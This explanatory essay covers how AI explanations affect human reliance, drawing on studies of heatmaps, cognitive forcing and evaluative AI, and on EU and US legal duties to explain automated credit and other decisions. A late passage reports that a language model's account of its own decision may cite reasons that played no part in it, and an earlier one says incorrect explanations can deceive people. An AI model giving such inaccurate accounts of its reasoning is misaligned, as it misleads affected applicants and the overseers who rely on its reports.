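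The heatmap adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the scan. Guo and colleagues prove the same for any explanation computed only from the model's output and information that the reader also has. An explanation can still help real doctors by drawing their attention to evidence they would otherwise miss or misjudge. These doctors score 54, so the most they could gain is 6 points. If they scored 56 with the heatmap in a trial, they would have made a third of the possible improvement. The calculation can also show before a trial that there is little to gain, for instance because people already use nearly all the evidence.

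Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier studies. In the study of fake hotel reviews, people's unaided judgements contained little useful information, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. In Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, most of the explanations added almost no information beyond people's own judgements, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this disappointing result before the experiment.

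The hotel study also tested heatmaps that highlighted words at random, and these raised accuracy by 7 points. The confidence intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap. Much of the improvement therefore can't have come from what the heatmaps showed about the reviews. The highlighting may have made the AI look more convincing, and since the AI was more accurate than people, following it more often would have been enough to raise their scores. The benchmark measures how much an explanation could help but doesn't show why people improved.

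### Where the accounts disagree

All three accounts can explain why highlighting helped people so little in judging the beer reviews. Each review took only about 17 seconds to judge, the highlights didn't prove the AI's answer, and people were already good at the task. Other cases would distinguish among the accounts.

A complete proof that takes an hour to read lets a determined reader verify the answer, as Fok and Weld require, but Vasconcelos and colleagues' account predicts that most people won't read it. It also predicts that people will check more if they earn more for correct answers, even though the explanation is no easier to verify. A route drawn through a very easy maze lets people verify the answer with little effort, but the ideal-reader calculation predicts almost no benefit, since people would rarely get such a maze wrong without it.

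Highlighted words helped people identify fake hotel reviews, even though highlights can't verify that someone never stayed at a hotel. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful without allowing verification, for example by showing that the AI is unreliable and so encouraging people to use what they know. This is a good objection to the claim that only verifiable explanations can improve decisions. But Fok and Weld were concerned with complementary performance, and people with the AI's help were still less accurate on hotel reviews than the AI alone. A person can improve their score by following a more accurate AI more often, without recognising its errors, but to beat the AI they must correct some of those errors. Fok and Weld may therefore still be right that complementary performance requires explanations people can use to verify the AI's answer.

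### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. One design required people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, and another made them wait for the AI's answer. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, the forcing designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less. Under the checking-cost account, waiting might work because thinking about the case takes no extra time when people can't get the advice immediately.

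People's dislike of these designs could be a serious problem outside an experiment, because an employee who has to enter an answer before seeing the AI's can enter anything to get past the screen. Answering first also doesn't make people read the explanation that follows. All the participants in Spillner and colleagues' study had to answer first, and many still barely looked at the explanation.

The wider record of attempts to improve reliance on AI is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, of which 7 reported that an intervention helped people rely on AI appropriately, 5 that it made their reliance worse and 6 that it had no clear effect.

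### Arguments for and against each option

Tim Miller proposed a larger change called evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option but doesn't recommend one, leaving the person to choose. A loan officer might see that the applicant's income supports approval, while their debt and short time in the job count against it.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this idea on reporting illegal posts. On a mock social network, 450 participants chose which provision of German law a post broke. A third had no AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each participant with an AI reported one post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong. In the for-and-against version, the researchers made the AI wrong by giving an incorrect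 provision stronger arguments than the others.

| Measure | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Chose a severe action, such as removal, after an overly broad AI error | 81.5% | 91.7% |

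The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large and statistically clear. The extra half-minute is borderline significant, and the other two differences could be due to chance. If the accuracy figures are right, arguments for and against would produce more correct reports overall only when the AI was wrong in more than about one case in seven. With a more accurate AI, the losses on its correct answers would outweigh the gains on its errors.

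Evaluative AI helped most when the wrong provision was a plausible near miss. Its advantage was much smaller for clearly irrelevant provisions, which people could more easily reject in either version. It did not reduce excessive removals after overly broad errors. Nearly everyone in both groups failed to select the option for out-of-scope cases when the AI's error was irrelevant to the post, so the study could not show whether either design reduced this mistake. The reasons people wrote for their reports were no better than those of people who had no AI, though a platform needs good reasons to act on a report.

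The conventional version highlighted the AI's suggestion in advance and the evaluative version highlighted nothing, so removing the highlighting might have prevented many errors even without arguments on both sides. The main accuracy tests compared only the two AI versions, so they don't show how much either improved on having no AI. A useful next experiment would show one suggestion without highlighting it, or highlight one option while giving arguments for all of them.

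### When the explanation is wrong

Most experiments on overreliance use wrong advice, but an explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues studied this with people identifying birds, and concluded that incorrect explanations can deceive people. For example, someone might correctly accept that a bird is a sparrow but learn to recognise sparrows by the wrong feature, and then misidentify the next bird. Researchers would miss this harm if they measured accuracy only on the first bird.

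People often don't treat a bad explanation as a warning. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research in which most people who received correct advice with a flawed explanation tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the advice. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than errors in text, and a wrong picture with wrong text could doubly mislead people. When the picture and text contradicted each other, people were more likely to question the AI's decision.

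## What explanation does the law give to a person affected by a decision?

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had found her not creditworthy enough. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had reached that result. In her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 on how companies in the EU must explain automated decisions.

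### What the credit agency had to explain

The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The information also seemed to be wrong, because the score she received showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

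The agency disclosed nothing more, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert said she should get the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also said she should get a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

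The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Even if its system is complicated, the company must give a concise, easily understood explanation of which of the person's data it used and how.

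Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. "Equal weighting" is short and plain, but CK could not work out from it why she had been found a bad risk. The Court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can exercise their right to contest it under Article 22 of the GDPR.

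Telling the refused loan applicant "we considered your income, debt and time in your job" would be as vague as what CK received. A better explanation would add that an income of 30,000 and two years in the job did not make up for a debt of 12,000, and that the lender would have approved the loan with an income of 47,500.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't easily avoid this right by leaving the refusal to another firm. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). But the refusal may fall outside the rule if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and reaches their own decision.

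The revised Consumer Credit Directive, a newer EU law that has applied since 20 November 2026, partly fills this gap for borrowers. Under Article 18(8), a borrower can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision if the credit assessment involves any automated processing of personal data.

### Does the judgment require a counterfactual?

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Court wrote that the Vienna court "could" find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. SmarterArticles describes this as more or less a counterfactual explanation, which is fair as a description of the content. But by writing "could", the Court accepted this as one way to explain profiling of this kind without making it compulsory.

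The legal wording is also broader than the technical definition of a counterfactual. The lender could tell the applicant that an income of 47,500 would have been enough, which is a counterfactual. It could also say that clearing the whole debt would not have changed the refusal. This also describes the effect of a variation, and could save the applicant from a costly mistake, but it isn't a counterfactual because the decision stays the same.

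It is also unclear which result has to change. Elsewhere the Court gives a credit profile as an example of a "result". In CK's case the agency produced the profile and the phone operator refused the contract. The agency could perhaps have told her what would have improved her score without knowing what score the operator required, but she would have needed that figure to learn what would have got her the contract.

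The passage is about a decision that has already been made. It doesn't require the company to find the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, or a change the person could actually make. It also doesn't require the company to approve the person if they make the change. The judgment therefore gives someone seeking recourse much less than the word "counterfactual" might suggest.

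### Trade secrets

The agency had argued that it could withhold further details as a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see.

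CK might therefore never see the formula, but the company can't make that decision alone. The same procedure applies to the expert's list of other people's scores.

### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The right applies to decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to SmarterArticles, the annex includes systems for recruitment, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

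Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, so it applies when the loan officer sees a score of 0.20 and then refuses the application. However, Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so Article 86 may add little for borrowers now that the Consumer Credit Directive applies.

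Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For the loan, this would include the score, the threshold and what the officer did with them. The article covers the decision module and the people around it more directly than the GDPR does, but it doesn't expressly require the deployer to explain how the model turned the applicant's data into a score.

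The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not amended, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

It is much less certain whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, but the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. A deployer could argue that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. An affected person could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

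The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because, for most high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this rules out almost every request made today, and a lender that kept an old system unchanged could keep refusing requests after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending text gives providers' need for time as one reason for the exemption, so a court might decide that the exemption was never meant to remove an individual's right to an explanation, but until a court does, lenders have a strong argument for refusing requests.

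Agent Liability EU explains that deployers are supposed to get the information they need from the system's provider under Article 13. That article has been postponed, so a deployer might owe an explanation before the provider has to supply the information needed to produce it.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law imposes a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An explanation such as "Your score was −1.4 and you needed 0" would therefore not be enough.

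The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, published two circulars on how lenders must explain credit refusals when they use complex models. Under the first, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too opaque for them to identify those reasons accurately. The second, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), covered the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Ticking a box was enough only if it gave the specific and principal reason for that refusal. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the second circular conflicted with existing law and created legal uncertainty.

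The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says the agency does not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from the guidance. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

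The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. On this point, it removed only the regulator's statement that a complex model is no excuse for not giving them. That conclusion seems to follow from the duty anyway, since a lender that doesn't know its principal reasons can't truthfully state them. In its notice, the CFPB gave general grounds for withdrawing all 67 documents and did not argue that this reading was wrong.

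### What a person can do with each explanation

| Duty | Understand | Correct data | Contest | Apply again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15, 16 and 22 | How the company used the person's data | Yes, the person can see the data and have errors corrected | Yes, with human intervention and a chance to give their view | Only if the company describes what would have changed the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic and risks of the assessment and its effect on the decision | Through the GDPR | Yes, with a review of the assessment and the decision | No specific help |
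| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Through the GDPR | No procedure of its own | No specific help |
| US reasons for refusing credit | The specific, principal reasons | A reason may reveal an error | No review as part of this duty | Reasons suggest what to improve, but not by how much |

The GDPR is strongest in helping people correct their data and contest decisions. If the lender had recorded the applicant's income as 3,000 instead of 30,000, the applicant could find the error by asking for the data, regardless of how the lender explained the decision. An American applicant who read "income insufficient" might suspect a mistake but would not learn which figure the lender had used. A separate US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires anyone who acts against a person because of information in a consumer report, including employers and landlords,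 to notify that person.

None of these duties obliges a lender to tell an applicant what would get them approved next time.

### Which methods could supply the reasons?

A lender that uses a one-line formula can read the true reasons for a decision directly from the formula and put them into words. If it uses a large neural network, it needs another method, and which one is suitable depends on the lender's legal duty.

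To explain a decision under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender could change the applicant's data, rerun the whole system and report the result. The rerun must include the decision module as well as the model. SHAP scores are a poor substitute because they don't reliably show how a different income would have changed the result.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act calls for a record of the procedure. A log of the score, the threshold, any rule that applied and what the officer did would show the AI's role better than any attribution method could, but the officer would still have to give their own reasons.

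Feature scores fit the American duty best, because the lender has to pick the principal reasons from a longer list. The main reasons depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The refused applicant's biggest problem was income when compared with the average applicant, but time in the job when compared with someone who only just passes. Regulation B's official commentary accepts either comparison, so two lenders with the same formula could lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

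A language model's account of its own decision is the least suitable of these methods, because it may include a reason that is typical of loan refusals but had no effect on this one. A lender could use the account as a draft, but would have to test each reason by changing the input and checking whether the decision changes.

### Does anyone check that the reasons are true?

The Vienna court worried that the right would be worthless if a company could give false information. The Court of Justice partly answered this by requiring an explanation of what the company "actually applied", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. It also held that the agency had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal. But it did not hold that CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself.

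Authorities and courts therefore do most of the checking of explanations. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company. If the company claims that its formula is a trade secret, the authority or court that decides the dispute sees both the formula and the explanation. It could rerun the lender's system with an income of 47,500 and see whether the system approves the loan, provided the lender has kept the version of the model, threshold and rules that it used at the time. The rerun would not show whether the lender had chosen an unhelpful example from many true ones.

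Such checks usually depend on someone complaining and persisting. CK won her case in Austria in 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what the agency had to tell her. The Vienna authority that should have enforced the 2019 ruling had accepted an explanation that contradicted the refusal.

The other duties give applicants no better assurance. Article 86 creates no process for checking individual explanations. The amended AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about AI systems, but the rules that require much of that documentation have been postponed. In the United States, the CFPB announced in its withdrawal notice that it was reducing enforcement to what statute requires, though state attorneys general and other federal agencies can still act.

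SmarterArticles reports that a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and that three researchers in Germany have shown that popular explanation methods can't tell people whether a decision about them was wrong. "Fiction" is too strong a word when a lender's formula fits on one line, or when an authority has rerun a counterfactual. The German finding is a limit because a perfectly faithful explanation can describe a bad decision. But a person contesting a refusal can often supply the missing information, for instance by proving that they earn more than the lender thought.
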